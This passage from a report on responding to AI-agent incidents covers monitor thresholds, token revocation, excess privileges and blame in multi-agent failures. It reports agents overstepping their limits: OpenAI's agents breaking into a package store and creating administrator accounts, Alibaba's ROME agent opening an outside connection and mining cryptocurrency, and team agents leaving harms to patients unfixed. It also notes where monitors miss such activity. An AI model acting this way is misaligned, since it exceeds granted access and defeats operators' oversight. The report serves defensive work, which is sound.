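A company with 1,000 such runs a day would have to investigate about 180 of them, or 18%. For runs of 1,000 steps, like those of the agents that built video games, the share rises to 63%. In practice, false alarms tend to cluster in the same runs, which reduces the number of runs flagged but not the number of alerts.

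Real systems produce similar numbers. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that about 10% of one team's sessions contained a blocked action, and presents this as evidence that the check is "doing real work". That may be true, but a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per call would produce the same figure in sessions of about 26 calls, even if the agent never misbehaved. To tell whether the check is catching real problems, the team would need to know how many of the blocks were justified.

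The burden of review is even greater when incidents are rare. When Anthropic widened its search for tests in which Claude had attacked real systems, it scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million (about 2%), too many for any human team to read, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about, or one for every 2.3 million flagged transcripts.

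Requiring two flags close together can reduce false alarms. With an error rate of 0.1% per step, only about 0.4% of harmless 200-step runs would have two false flags within 20 steps. The real improvement would be smaller, since a model that wrongly flags one step will probably wrongly flag the next. This approach also fails when a single step does all the damage, so it is unsuitable for payments or deletions.

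### When to raise an alert, and what to check first

An operator can set thresholds by running each detector over a month of past runs and counting the alerts. If an agent completes 1,000 harmless runs a day and the team can investigate ten alerts from them, the detector can flag 1% of those runs. For runs of 200 steps, that is a false-alarm rate of about 0.005% per step. The thresholds below are starting points for the refund agent.

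| Detector | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | One attempted payment without a matching approval | Block the payment, pause the run and call a responder |
| Expected procedure | Any skipped safeguard, or a fit below 0.5 | Pause before the next step that is hard to undo |
| Second model | One flag before a step that is hard to undo, or two flags within 20 steps | Pause, and have a person review the run within 30 minutes |
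| Baseline | A habit shifts by more than three standard deviations over 400 tasks | Investigate during working hours and delay further updates |

The timing of the check matters as much as the threshold. According to AI News, OpenAI's monitor for its own agents assigns each interaction a severity level within 30 minutes after it ends and alerts the security team to possible problems. This is fast enough to detect drift across tasks, but too late to stop a payment made during the interaction.

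The first responder should check whether the agent is still running and whether its next steps could do harm that is hard to undo. If so, the responder should pause it before investigating further. RockCyber's *Agent Authorization Boundaries in Incident Response* (2026) then suggests asking, for each step, who issued the command, what task the agent may pursue, whether the action serves that task, and whether information went only where it was allowed.

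The responder next looks for the first step that fails one of these questions and checks the input the agent received just before it. A sudden deviation may follow an error message, a web page with hidden instructions or a misleading note from memory. If the agent drifted gradually, there may be no obvious turning point, so it is more useful to compare its current actions with the original request and check that the operator's rules are still in its context.

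Before declaring an incident, the responder should ask whether anyone approved a change to the task. They should also check a few other runs that used the same model version, tools and memory. If those runs show the same behaviour, the cause is probably an update or a shared note, and pausing one agent will not be enough.

A responder should dismiss the alert only after finding the permission that covers what the agent did. Tracing the activity to a known task, as OpenAI's staff did on 27 June, is not enough.

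## How do agents gain excess privileges, and how are these withdrawn?

A responder may find that an agent used a permission it should never have had. Some agents gain extra access by breaking in, as OpenAI's did in the package store, but agents often have too much access because of how people set them up.

### Five routes to excess privilege

The simplest way for an agent to gain excess privileges is to be given too many from the start. *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a team that builds a procurement agent to a tight deadline. To save work, the team gives the agent an existing service account (an account for a program instead of a person) with broad purchasing rights. Two weeks later, auditors find that the agent has awarded contracts without competition, renewed others at outdated prices and changed suppliers' bank details.

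Bradshaw's case is invented, but NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on agent identity, describes similar shortcuts in early deployments. Many developers give agents API keys, the fixed codes that programs use to call online services. These keys usually allow broad access, and anyone who obtains one can use it.

Permissions also accumulate over time. An administrator might give the payment agent access to a second database for the year-end accounts and forget to revoke it in January. If the agent asks for each extra permission, people may approve the requests without much thought. NIST warns that users who get frequent requests learn to click "allow" just to keep the work moving.

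Other agents inherit all of a user's rights. Many run on an employee's computer under the employee's account, so they can do everything the employee can, even if the task involves only one folder. The logs then show only the employee's name, so responders can't easily tell whether the employee or the agent took a given action.

An agent can also find credentials, such as keys and tokens, that people leave unprotected in configuration files, notes and logs. OpenAI's agents found logins for Hugging Face in a public dataset. Some software lets an agent ask the user for more information during a task, and NIST points out that the agent could use this feature to ask for a password.

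Finally, an agent can gain excess privileges through a more privileged agent or tool that acts on its requests. The law firm Reed Smith warns in its summary of *Careful Adoption* that an attacker who compromises an agent with few permissions may be able to influence a more powerful one that reads its output. Agents can also gain privileges this way without an attacker.

### The confused deputy

Security researchers call this last problem the "confused deputy". *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Customers shared a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to the protected directory where they were kept. The same directory held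 Tymshare's billing records.

One customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler had permission to write to that file, so the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

According to Hardy, the basic fault was that the compiler had authority from two sources, Tymshare and the customer, and no way to indicate which it was using. Tymshare later let programs switch between the two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred a "capability", a reference that identifies a file and carries permission to use it. Under that scheme, a customer would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and no customer had one for the billing file.

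The same thing can happen between agents. Suppose a company has a support agent that cannot read payroll files and a finance agent that can. An employee asks the support agent why a colleague's expenses are late. The support agent asks the finance agent for the colleague's payment records, and the finance agent sends the whole payroll file. The file server releases the file because the request comes from the finance agent, which has permission to read it. Nobody has stolen a credential, but the support agent now has data that neither it nor the employee should see.

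Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) predicts that agents will create such deputies "at superhuman rates". This is plausible because the compiler accepted only a file name from its users, whereas an agent accepts almost any request in ordinary language.

### Effective authority

An agent's effective authority is what it may do for a particular user on a particular task. It should be the overlap of three sets of permissions:

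effective authority = user's rights ∩ agent's rights ∩ task's scope

The symbol ∩ means that a permission must be in all three sets. Suppose Maria, an accounts clerk, asks the payment agent to draft this week's supplier payments. Maria isn't allowed to send payments, but the agent is, because it also works for managers.

| Permission | Maria | Agent | Task | Overlap | Shared account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
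| Read this week's invoices | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read suppliers' bank details | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Draft payments | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Send payments | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Email suppliers | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Change suppliers' bank details | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Read payroll | No | No | No | No | Yes |

The overlap contains three of the seven permissions. Suppose the company runs the agent on a service account that several finance programs share. The payment system can identify only that account, not Maria, the agent or the task, so the agent can use all seven permissions. Its instructions may still limit it to drafting payments, but nothing outside the model enforces them.

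The other routes remove different limits from the overlap. An agent that runs under Maria's own account has all her rights, and neither its own role nor the task restricts them. A confused deputy uses its own rights instead of those of the user who made the request.

The task's scope is the hardest of the three sets to enforce, because many systems recognise only broad permissions such as "can write payments". The OpenID Foundation (2026), a non-profit that develops login standards, wrote in a reply to NIST that users and agents expect more detailed control than organisations have implemented. Newer standards such as Rich Authorization Requests narrow this gap by letting a program request permission for a single payment to one supplier.

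The scope should also cover what the agent does at each destination. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) points out that a list of permitted destinations would not have flagged the messages that OpenAI's agents left in the package store, because the store was on the list. A rule that allowed agents only to read from the store could have flagged them.

### Delegated tokens

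A system can check the overlap only if it can identify the user, agent and task behind a request. Delegated tokens can provide this information. They usually follow OAuth 2.0, a standard for giving an application limited access to somebody's account. According to IDPro, an association of digital identity professionals, before such standards existed, websites asked for a user's password and logged in as that user.

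Under OAuth, an authorisation server issues an application an access token, a string of data that the application presents with each request. The token permits certain actions for a limited time. The server may also issue a refresh token, which the application can use to get new access tokens without asking the user again.

An extension of OAuth lets a program trade one token for another, for example when an agent needs to call a second service. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (also known as RFC 8693), distinguish two ways of acting for somebody. In impersonation, the agent receives some of Maria's rights and the second service cannot distinguish it from Maria. In delegation, the agent keeps its own identity and the token names both of them. The main contents of a delegated token might look like this:

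```
{
  "sub": "maria",
  "scope": "draft-payments",
  "act": {
    "sub": "payment-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "orchestrator" }
  }
}
```

The first "sub" (subject) identifies the person whose authority the agent is using. The outer "act" (actor) identifies the agent using that authority now, and the inner "act" identifies an earlier actor. Here, an orchestrator received Maria's request and passed it to the payment agent.

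This record helps responders work out who acted for whom, but it doesn't restrict access by itself. The standard requires the receiving service to ignore earlier actors when it decides whether to allow a request. The authorisation server therefore has to limit access when it issues each token, by narrowing the token's scope. It can also check the "may_act" field, which names who is allowed to act for the user.

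Delegation could have prevented the payroll mistake. If opening the file had required a token based on the employee's own rights, the server could have denied the finance agent access, because the employee had no right to read payroll.

Responders may not find a complete record, because the standard lets each server decide whether to name both parties. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) notes that existing specifications offer no consistent way to represent agents acting for users across different kinds of token. In *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) add that there are no common rules for preserving and checking the chain of actors over several exchanges. Both documents propose solutions, but they are still drafts.

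### Should a token last 5 minutes or 60?

Many applications check a token themselves, without contacting the server that issued it. This is fast, but the application may accept a token that the server has cancelled. Packt's *Managing tokens* explains that applications using Keycloak, an open-source login system, may keep accepting a token after its session has ended.

IDPro considers real-time revocation the more secure practice. It recommends that organisations not ready for this use short-lived, narrowly scoped tokens that work for only one client. Token lifetimes vary a lot, and the examples in the token-exchange standard include one token that lasts a minute and another that lasts an hour.

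The table below compares two access token lifetimes, assuming that responders cancel the agent's refresh token at a random moment, the application accepts the current access token until it expires, and the agent makes one call every five seconds.

| | 5-minute token | 60-minute token |
|---|---|---|
| Average access left after revocation | 2.5 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Longest access left | 5 minutes | 60 minutes |
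| Most calls in that time | 60 | 720 |
| Tokens needed for an eight-hour task | 96 | 8 |

The shorter lifetime helps most if somebody copies an access token, for example from a log. The copy stops working within five minutes, even if nobody notices the theft.

Shortening the lifetime of access tokens helps less against an agent that keeps renewing its access. The exposure then lasts from the agent's first misuse until responders revoke the refresh token, plus any time left on the last access token. If responders take 25 minutes, the exposure lasts at most 30 minutes with a 5-minute token and 85 minutes with a 60-minute one. If they take five and a half hours, as OpenAI did on 19 July, the maximums are 335 and 390 minutes, so the shorter token reduces the maximum exposure by only 14%. A company with slow responders would gain more by speeding them up than by shortening its tokens' lifetime.

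Tying a token to one client has a similar limit. The client has to prove that it holds a secret key, so a copied token is useless to anyone else. But this doesn't restrain an agent using its own token from its own machine.

### NIST and the OpenID Foundation

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) proposed a project on these problems in February 2026. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked for comments on its scope in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. According to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, the centre wants to build a demonstration from commercially available products and turn it into a practical guide for enterprises.

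The proposal drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NCCoE has since published a summary of them and a series of blog posts, the second of which is Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). But NCCoE is still collecting comments, according to its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and companies don't yet have the guide.

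NIST has settled on a general approach in which each agent has its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it. It thinks existing standards are a good foundation for this. It considers consumer services harder, because a company has little control over its customers' agents and may not be able to tell the agents from the customers.

In its white paper, the OpenID Foundation (2025) describes resources that organisations can already use for today's agents, but it considers delegated authority and access control for large numbers of highly autonomous agents to be unsolved long-term problems.

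NIST and CISA finished their guidance on tokens in September 2026. Jadhav (2026), in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*, reports that it advises US agencies and cloud providers on issuing, verifying and revoking tokens. NIST (2026) presents it mainly as a way to keep tokens from attackers. An organisation that can revoke tokens quickly is better prepared both for attackers and for an agent that misuses its own token.

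### The ROME training agent

A team at the Chinese company Alibaba trained a model called ROME to work as an agent. During training, ROME practised tasks by calling tools and running code on Alibaba's cloud servers. *Let It Flow* (2025), the team's technical report, reports that the cloud's firewall raised a burst of severe alerts about these servers early one morning. Some alerts were about attempts to reach the internal network, and others were about traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining.

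The researchers first suspected a badly configured network or an outside attacker. But the alerts recurred at irregular intervals over several runs, so they compared the firewall's timestamps with their training records. The strange traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code.

The agent opened a connection that gave an outside computer a way into an Alibaba server, and it diverted processors from training to cryptocurrency mining. Neither action was part of its tasks or needed to complete them. The researchers regard both as side effects of training an agent to use tools on its own.

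Much of the problem in the *Let It Flow* incident was access that was too broad from the start, since the servers could already make outside connections and the agent already had processors to work with. The outside connection then made the problem worse by creating a new way in. The paper does not describe the agent stealing a credential.

The firewall caught the activity because it monitored the network directly. A check on the agent's tool calls might have missed it. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* explains that a list of permitted destinations could have flagged the connection only if the agent had used a tool that recorded the destination. The list would not have caught a connection opened from inside a general command.

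Afterwards the team tightened the model's restrictions and changed its training, according to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026). The new training data included tasks with hidden security traps, along with examples of how to complete them safely.

The researchers do not mention revoking any credentials after the incident. That is reasonable for the mining, which apparently needed none. But somebody else might have used the outside connection to get into the server, so responders in that position should treat every secret stored there as exposed.

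### Withdrawing an agent's access

Under the password playbook, responders disable one account and end its sessions. An agent may have used many identities and created others, so its playbook needs more steps. Responders should immediately start revoking the credentials they know about while they look for the rest.

1. **List every identity the agent used or created.** The list should include user and service accounts, API keys, tokens, open sessions, connected applications and any agents it started. Responders can compile it from the trajectory and check it against the login system's own records, because the agent may have created accounts inside a command that the trajectory records poorly. At OpenAI, this search turned up 22 administrator accounts.
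2. **Revoke refresh tokens as well as access tokens.** If responders cancel only the access token, the agent can use its refresh token to get another, so the refresh token should go first.
3. **Rotate exposed secrets.** This means replacing a password or key and cancelling the old one. It applies to every secret the agent could read, even if it never used it, because a copy may remain in its memory or a log. The new secret must go somewhere the agent cannot read. If the secret belongs to another organisation, only that organisation can replace it, so responders have to tell it.
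4. **Find derived credentials.** These are credentials that the agent obtained by using another one, such as a token it received in an exchange or a key it created as an administrator. Responders search the authorisation server's records for anything issued on the strength of a revoked credential, then repeat the search for each result until they find nothing new.
5. **Check systems that accept a token until it expires.** Responders can give these systems a list of cancelled tokens or make them ask the issuing server about each one. In an emergency, they can replace the key that the server uses to sign tokens, although this cancels everyone else's tokens too. If none of this is possible, they should block the agent's connection until the last token has expired.
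6. **Test the result.** Responders try the old credentials, confirm that every system refuses them and set an alert for any later attempt to use them.

Teams can easily overlook credentials derived from other credentials. Suppose three agents each exchange an orchestrator's token for one of their own, and each then obtains two more tokens for other services. There are now 1 + 3 + 6 = 10 tokens, and revoking the orchestrator's token may leave the other nine working because, as Jones and colleagues explain, an exchange does not closely link the new token to the old one. Some systems also revoke derived tokens, but the standard doesn't require it, so a company should test whether its own systems do this before an incident.

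Withdrawing privileges is much easier if each agent has its own identity. If the agent was using Maria's account, revoking its access also locks Maria out. If it was using the shared finance account, revoking the credential also stops several other programs, so somebody may hesitate to do it. With a delegated token, responders can withdraw the payment agent's authority to act for Maria and leave everything else running.

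### Does revocation help if the agent stayed within its permissions?

A commenter on NIST's post objected that permissions control what an agent can access but not what it does with that access. If so, revoking permissions might seem to do little when an agent has only used permissions it already had.

For example, cancelling the payment agent's token does not recover the money from the forty early payments, and a new token with the same rights would let the agent pay early again. Similarly, OpenAI's agents soon returned to the internet after losing their credentials in July.

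Revocation may also come too late. At one payment every five seconds, the agent could send all forty in 200 seconds, before even a 5-minute token expired. A limit of five payments per approval, enforced by the payment system, would have stopped it much earlier.

Sometimes responders have no excess privilege to revoke. ROME's mining used processors that the agent already had, and Anthropic's agents needed no credentials to submit visa applications on a public website. Even when responders can cancel a credential, some connections opened with it stay open and have to be closed separately.

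When an action needs a credential, revoking that credential stops the action whether or not the agent had permission to take it. A payment system that rejects cancelled tokens will block the agent's next payment whether the agent has misread its instructions or is obeying an attacker. Revocation is therefore useful at the start of an incident, when responders don't yet know the cause.

The objection also depends on the agent's permissions being fixed. In Maria's case, the agent can change a supplier's bank details without exceeding the shared account's permissions. Responders can cancel that access and issue a token with only the three permissions in the overlap, so the agent can't change bank details again.

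The objection remains correct about those three permissions. The agent could still draft a payment for the wrong amount, and no change to its credentials would prevent that without also preventing its work. Before restoring access, the operator should therefore identify the narrowest permissions the task requires and check whether the agent could cause the same harm with them. If it could, the operator needs to add another control, such as a spending limit or a manager's approval of each payment, before issuing a new token.

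## Who is responsible when several agents cause an incident together?

Responders can narrow an agent's permissions only if they know which agent was at fault, and that is harder to establish when agents pass work to each other. Suppose a manager asks for twelve laptops and sets a spending cap of $10,000. A planner agent picks a laptop model and writes an order plan, but leaves out the cap. An executor agent has instructions to check every order against the manager's request, but it places this one without checking, and the company spends $18,000.

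When people at the company ask who is responsible, they may be asking different questions, and a playbook should deal with each separately. An engineer wants to know which agent's step caused the overspending, so that it doesn't happen again. The manager wants to know who will call the supplier and hold the next order. The finance director wants to know which organisation has to bear the cost. The call can't wait for the engineer's findings, and who bears the cost may depend on a contract that isn't in the agents' logs.

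### The earliest decisive error

Researchers use the term failure attribution for finding which agent caused a failure, and at which step. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proposes treating a mistake as decisive if replacing it with a correct action would make the failed run succeed. The earlier steps stay the same, and the later ones can change in response to the correction.

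In symbols, Z is 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. A mistake by agent i at step t is decisive if:

Z(original run) = 1 and Z(run with that mistake corrected) = 0

When a run contains several decisive errors, Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to the earliest one and to the agent that made it. They don't count mistakes that made no difference, such as a misspelt supplier name that a later agent corrected.

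To test whether software can apply this rule, they built a benchmark called Who&When from 184 failed tasks. For 126 of these, an algorithm had assembled a separate team of agents for each task. The other 58 failures came from Magentic-One, a general-purpose team of five agents designed by people. Three experts spent 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per failure, labelling the responsible agent and step. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled these by discussion.

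Zhang and colleagues then asked GPT-4o to identify the responsible agent and step from the logs. The best method for each task found the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time. When GPT-4o judged a whole log at once, it did worse than random guessing at finding the step. On the longest logs, of roughly 90 to 130 steps, it almost never found the right step.

### How accurate is attribution now?

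Scores have risen a lot since then, partly because researchers organise the log before the judge reads it. In *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026) have one agent draw a graph of what each agent received and passed on. A second agent starts from a suspicious point and follows the links backwards, checking each one against the original log. Using Claude Opus 5 in both cases, this method raised accuracy on steps from 46.4% to 55.2% for the algorithm-built teams.

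*CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) uses fixed rules to trace the final result back through handoffs and through numbers or names that reappear in later steps. The judge then gets detailed records of only the linked steps, plus a short overview of the rest. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead presents a benchmark, TraceElephant, whose logs include everything each agent received as well as what it wrote.

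| Test | Failures | Did the judge see the correct answer to the task? | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, best original methods (Zhang and colleagues) | 184 | In half of the tests | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When, algorithm-built teams (Bakish and colleagues) | 125 | No | 71.2% | 55.2% |
| Who&When, hand-built team (Bakish and colleagues) | 58 | No | 63.8% | 29.3% |
| Who&When, all teams (Luo and colleagues) | 184 | Yes | 69.6% | 46.2% |
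| TraceElephant, full logs (Chen and colleagues) | 220 | Yes | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| LongRCA, long runs (Luo and colleagues) | 1,140 | No | 52.3% | 23.6% |

The best figure depends heavily on the length of the run. The algorithm-built teams took fewer than nine steps on average, so a random guess would find the right step about 19% of the time. Runs in LongRCA average 156 steps, which is closer to real work. The judge found the exact step in less than a quarter of those cases and came within five steps of it in 36%.

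Giving the judge the correct answer also helps, but responders often don't have it. In the laptop case they know what the order should have looked like, but in a failed research task they may not know the correct answer.

Missing records make failures harder to attribute. Chen and colleagues estimate that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of the Who&When failures from the logs, because the logs leave out the agents' inputs. In their own tests, hiding the inputs and the description of the system cut accuracy in identifying the step that caused the failure from 30% to 17%. Re-running the system from a suspicious step raised accuracy only slightly, from 30% to 33%.

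The benchmarks themselves have flaws. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) warns that a method can score well by learning where in a run the labelled step tends to fall, so the paper measures how much methods improve on a guess based on position alone. Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark, avoids doubtful labels because its makers inserted the errors themselves and know exactly where each one is. According to *ReCast* (2026), they added one error to each of many successful runs and kept the 12,326 that then failed. However, *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found cues in the data that help reveal the inserted errors, so real mistakes may be harder to spot.

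Responders can still use these tools, especially to look for patterns. Zhang and colleagues found that all three of their methods identified the agent that failed most often in the hand-built team, even though they were often wrong about individual runs. A company with fifty minor incidents could use such a tool to decide which agent to examine first. The tool need not be expensive. In *CoEvo-RSI*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a nine-billion-parameter model that beat the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro by 14 percentage points at naming the responsible agent on TraceElephant.

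For a single serious incident, a controlled replay gives better evidence. *CARE* (2026), which describes a system for improving customer-service agents, varies the model, the written procedure and the tools separately where feasible. If it can't isolate a cause, it keeps the label "multi-cause or unknown". A playbook needs that option too, because a form with space for only one cause forces investigators to name one even when the evidence doesn't identify it.

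### When harm takes two mistakes

In the laptop case, correcting either agent's mistake would have prevented the overspending. The planner's mistake came first, so only the planner is responsible under Zhang and colleagues' rule. An engineer who followed the rule would fix the planner but keep an executor that doesn't check its orders.

Other rules give different answers. Chen and colleagues don't count an early mistake as decisive while a later agent still has the job of catching it. By their rule the executor is responsible, but the planner would be if checking were not part of the executor's job. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, re-runs the agents from each step in turn and looks for the last step where a fresh decision could still have rescued the run, which also points to the executor. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that one failure can have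 several valid attributions, so the task should be to list them with reasons.

The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, divides the harm between the mistakes. Each mistake's share is the average change in harm when it is added, taken over every order in which the mistakes can be added one at a time. Neither the planner's omission nor the executor's lapse does harm by itself, because a careful executor would notice the excess, and a plan that included the cap would keep the order within it.

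| Order of adding the mistakes | Harm added by the planner's mistake | Harm added by the executor's mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Planner first, then executor | 0 | 1 |
| Executor first, then planner | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Each agent therefore gets half. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) calls this kind of division fair because agents with equal effects get equal shares, agents with no effect get nothing, and the shares add up to the whole outcome.

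Real agents don't make the same mistake every time, so Shah works with probabilities. For each combination of steps, his software keeps what the agents did at those steps, lets them decide again at the others and measures how often the run fails. He tested it on an artificial case in which a run fails only if two steps both go wrong, and each has a 30% chance of going wrong when rerun. The correct share of responsibility for each of the two steps is 0.455, and the software estimated 0.44 and 0.45. It assigned almost no responsibility to a third, harmless step.

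The method takes a lot of computation because a run of 20 steps has more than a million combinations, so Shah's software tries only a sample. The method also needs simulated tools, because replaying the laptop case with real tools would place new orders for laptops.

Shapley values can also mislead an engineer about what to fix. Suppose the planner leaves out the cap in one run out of 100, while the executor skips its check in half of all runs. If v is the chance of overspending, then:

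- v = 0.005 if both agents decide again
- v = 0.5 if only the planner's mistake stays
- v = 0.01 if only the executor's mistake stays
- v = 1 if both mistakes stay

planner's share = ½(0.5 − 0.005) + ½(1 − 0.01) ≈ 0.74

executor's share = ½(0.01 − 0.005) + ½(1 − 0.5) ≈ 0.25

The planner gets most of the blame because its mistake was unusual. But the executor's routine failure to check instructions is probably the more urgent problem, since a working check would also catch errors from every other planner that sends it instructions. The shares of blame measure how much each mistake contributed to this outcome, without accounting for which agent was supposed to prevent it.

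### How teams of agents fail

Knowing how a system failed can be more useful for repairing it than knowing which agent caused the failure. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) identifies 14 ways in which teams of agents fail, based on a close study of 150 runs. The annotators agreed well on the labels (κ = 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement). The full dataset has more than 1,600 runs from seven software frameworks.

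The 14 failure modes fall into three groups. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) matches each group with a place where people can put checks. The laptop examples are this report's own.

| Group | How it could cause the overspending | Where to put a check |
|---|---|---|
| System design | The executor's instructions never mention checking the budget | The description of each agent's task and role |
| Misalignment between agents | The planner knows the cap but doesn't pass it on | The handoff from one agent to the next |
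| Task verification | The executor treats the order as finished without comparing it with the request | The conditions for counting the work as complete |

The laptop incident belongs in the last two groups, so the company should repair both the handoff and the final check. A later taxonomy, in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), also allows several labels for one failure, because the failure's causes can interact.

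Pustozerova and colleagues point out that an incident can arise from the way components interact, even when every component performs as expected. An executor with no instruction to check budgets, for example, would have done exactly what its designers asked, so checking each agent separately would reveal no fault.

### Do agents leave problems to each other?

People in a group often leave a problem for somebody else, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for this in agents. They gave a task either to one agent or to a team of nine, with a project manager and eight programmers. All the agents in a team ran on the same Claude model, and none had a hostile or conflicting role.

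One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. These goals were incompatible. Treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Even a perfect program would have to treat 27 of them, at an average cost of:

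(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445

The agents therefore had to choose between safety and savings. Programs written by teams running on Claude Mythos Preview caught about 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than programs written by the same model working alone. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6 and about 5 points for Opus 4.1.

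In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A company can't predict how a team will behave from tests of one agent, or even from tests of the same team on other tasks.

Srinivasan and colleagues had another Claude model read the transcripts of each run to see whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed that it would harm patients and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often. An agent that saw a problem outside its own part of the work was more likely to ignore it, excuse it or leave it to another agent. This is partly a side effect of training agents to follow instructions closely, which is usually desirable.

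The next table gives the average improvement over an ordinary team in the sepsis task. The last column is an estimate of how much of each improvement came from more testing, noticing and fixing.

| Arrangement | Extra share of sepsis cases caught | Share explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| One agent working alone | 24 points | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 13 points (not statistically significant) | 74% |
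| Team with a safety lead | 26 points | 76% |
| Team with a safety document | 15 points | 6% |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 32 points | 62% |

The safety lead, one of the programmers, was responsible for the safety of the whole program and could change any file, whoever had written it. Before dividing up the work, the project manager wrote the safety document, which set out what the finished program had to achieve. The document seems to have made the agents more cautious about their own parts without making them check the whole program.

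The group chat helped two of the more capable models somewhat with the sepsis task, but was unreliable overall. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system did not reliably help either. The most reliable arrangement gave one agent the duty and the power to fix problems, and gave every agent a written statement of the limits.

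The evidence for diffusion of responsibility is good but not conclusive. Diffusion of responsibility explained the gap much less well in the news task than in the sepsis task. The model that labelled the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its labels, although it had to support them with quotations. All the agents were Claude models. Srinivasan and colleagues treat the single agent's choice as the right one, but some operators might prefer a cheaper program that catches fewer cases.

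An operator could apply the findings to the laptop case with little effort. The orchestrator could send every agent a short document that includes the $10,000 cap, and a safety lead could compare the final order with the manager's request. But a lead that can change everything has very broad privileges, so it is an attractive target for prompt injection. For purchases, it might be enough if the lead could only read everything and block an order. Srinivasan and colleagues did not test a lead with such limited privileges, so a company should try this on its own tasks first.

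### Who has to act now?

An agent acting as safety lead can't explain a decision to a customer or face disciplinary action, and it may be part of the incident. Companies therefore need people responsible for their agents. The following scheme extends the incident commander's role to incidents involving several agents.

| Role | Who holds it | What they may do without asking anyone |
|---|---|---|
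| Agent owner | One named employee per agent, with a deputy for nights and holidays | Pause the agent and withdraw its access |
| Owner of a shared resource | One named employee for each memory, file store or channel that several agents use | Close it to agents |
| Incident commander | One person across all the teams involved | Pause any of the agents, even if its owner objects |
| Outside contact | One person at each other company whose agents take part | Pause that company's agent |

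The owner should be an individual, since a team's shared inbox recreates the problem Srinivasan and colleagues found. An agent shouldn't receive credentials until it has an owner. Any agents it starts should have the same owner, so nobody has to search for one during an incident. Shared resources also need owners because agents may use them in ways nobody planned, as OpenAI's agents did when they used a package store as a message board.

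In the laptop case, the executor's owner would pause the executor and cancel the order. The planner's owner would look for other plans that lack a cap. The commander would decide who calls the supplier and whether to pause the other agents that use the same planner. None of them needs to know whose mistake was decisive. If nobody can tell within a few minutes which agent is causing the harm, the commander should decide whether to pause the whole chain.

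The owners' knowledge is essential to the investigation, but they shouldn't run it alone, because each has a reason to blame somebody else's agent. The investigation should also cover the people who set up the chain. Pustozerova and colleagues list the person or agent that started the task, faulty communication between agents, and deployment problems among the possible origins of an incident.

A named owner can become a scapegoat if they are only listed in a register. An employee who owns 200 agents, can't read their logs and needs a director's permission to pause one doesn't meaningfully control them. A company should therefore limit how many agents one person owns, and should hold owners accountable for what they could see and do. If the owner had warned that the executor skipped its checks and a director kept it running anyway, the director is responsible for that decision.

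The scheme is harder to apply when the agents belong to different companies. Suppose the supplier's sales agent talked the executor into buying a more expensive laptop. The buyer's commander can't give orders to the supplier's staff or switch off their agent. The two companies could agree on a rule like this before they let their agents deal with each other:

1. Each company pauses its own agent when the other reports continuing harm, and investigates afterwards.
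2. A company whose money, data or systems are at risk may block the other company's agent immediately, without proving that it is at fault.
3. The company suffering the harm coordinates the response, because it can see whether the harm has stopped. If both are suffering harm, the one whose agent started the exchange coordinates.
4. Each company names a contact who can be reached within 30 minutes, and keeps its agent's records until both agree to close the case.

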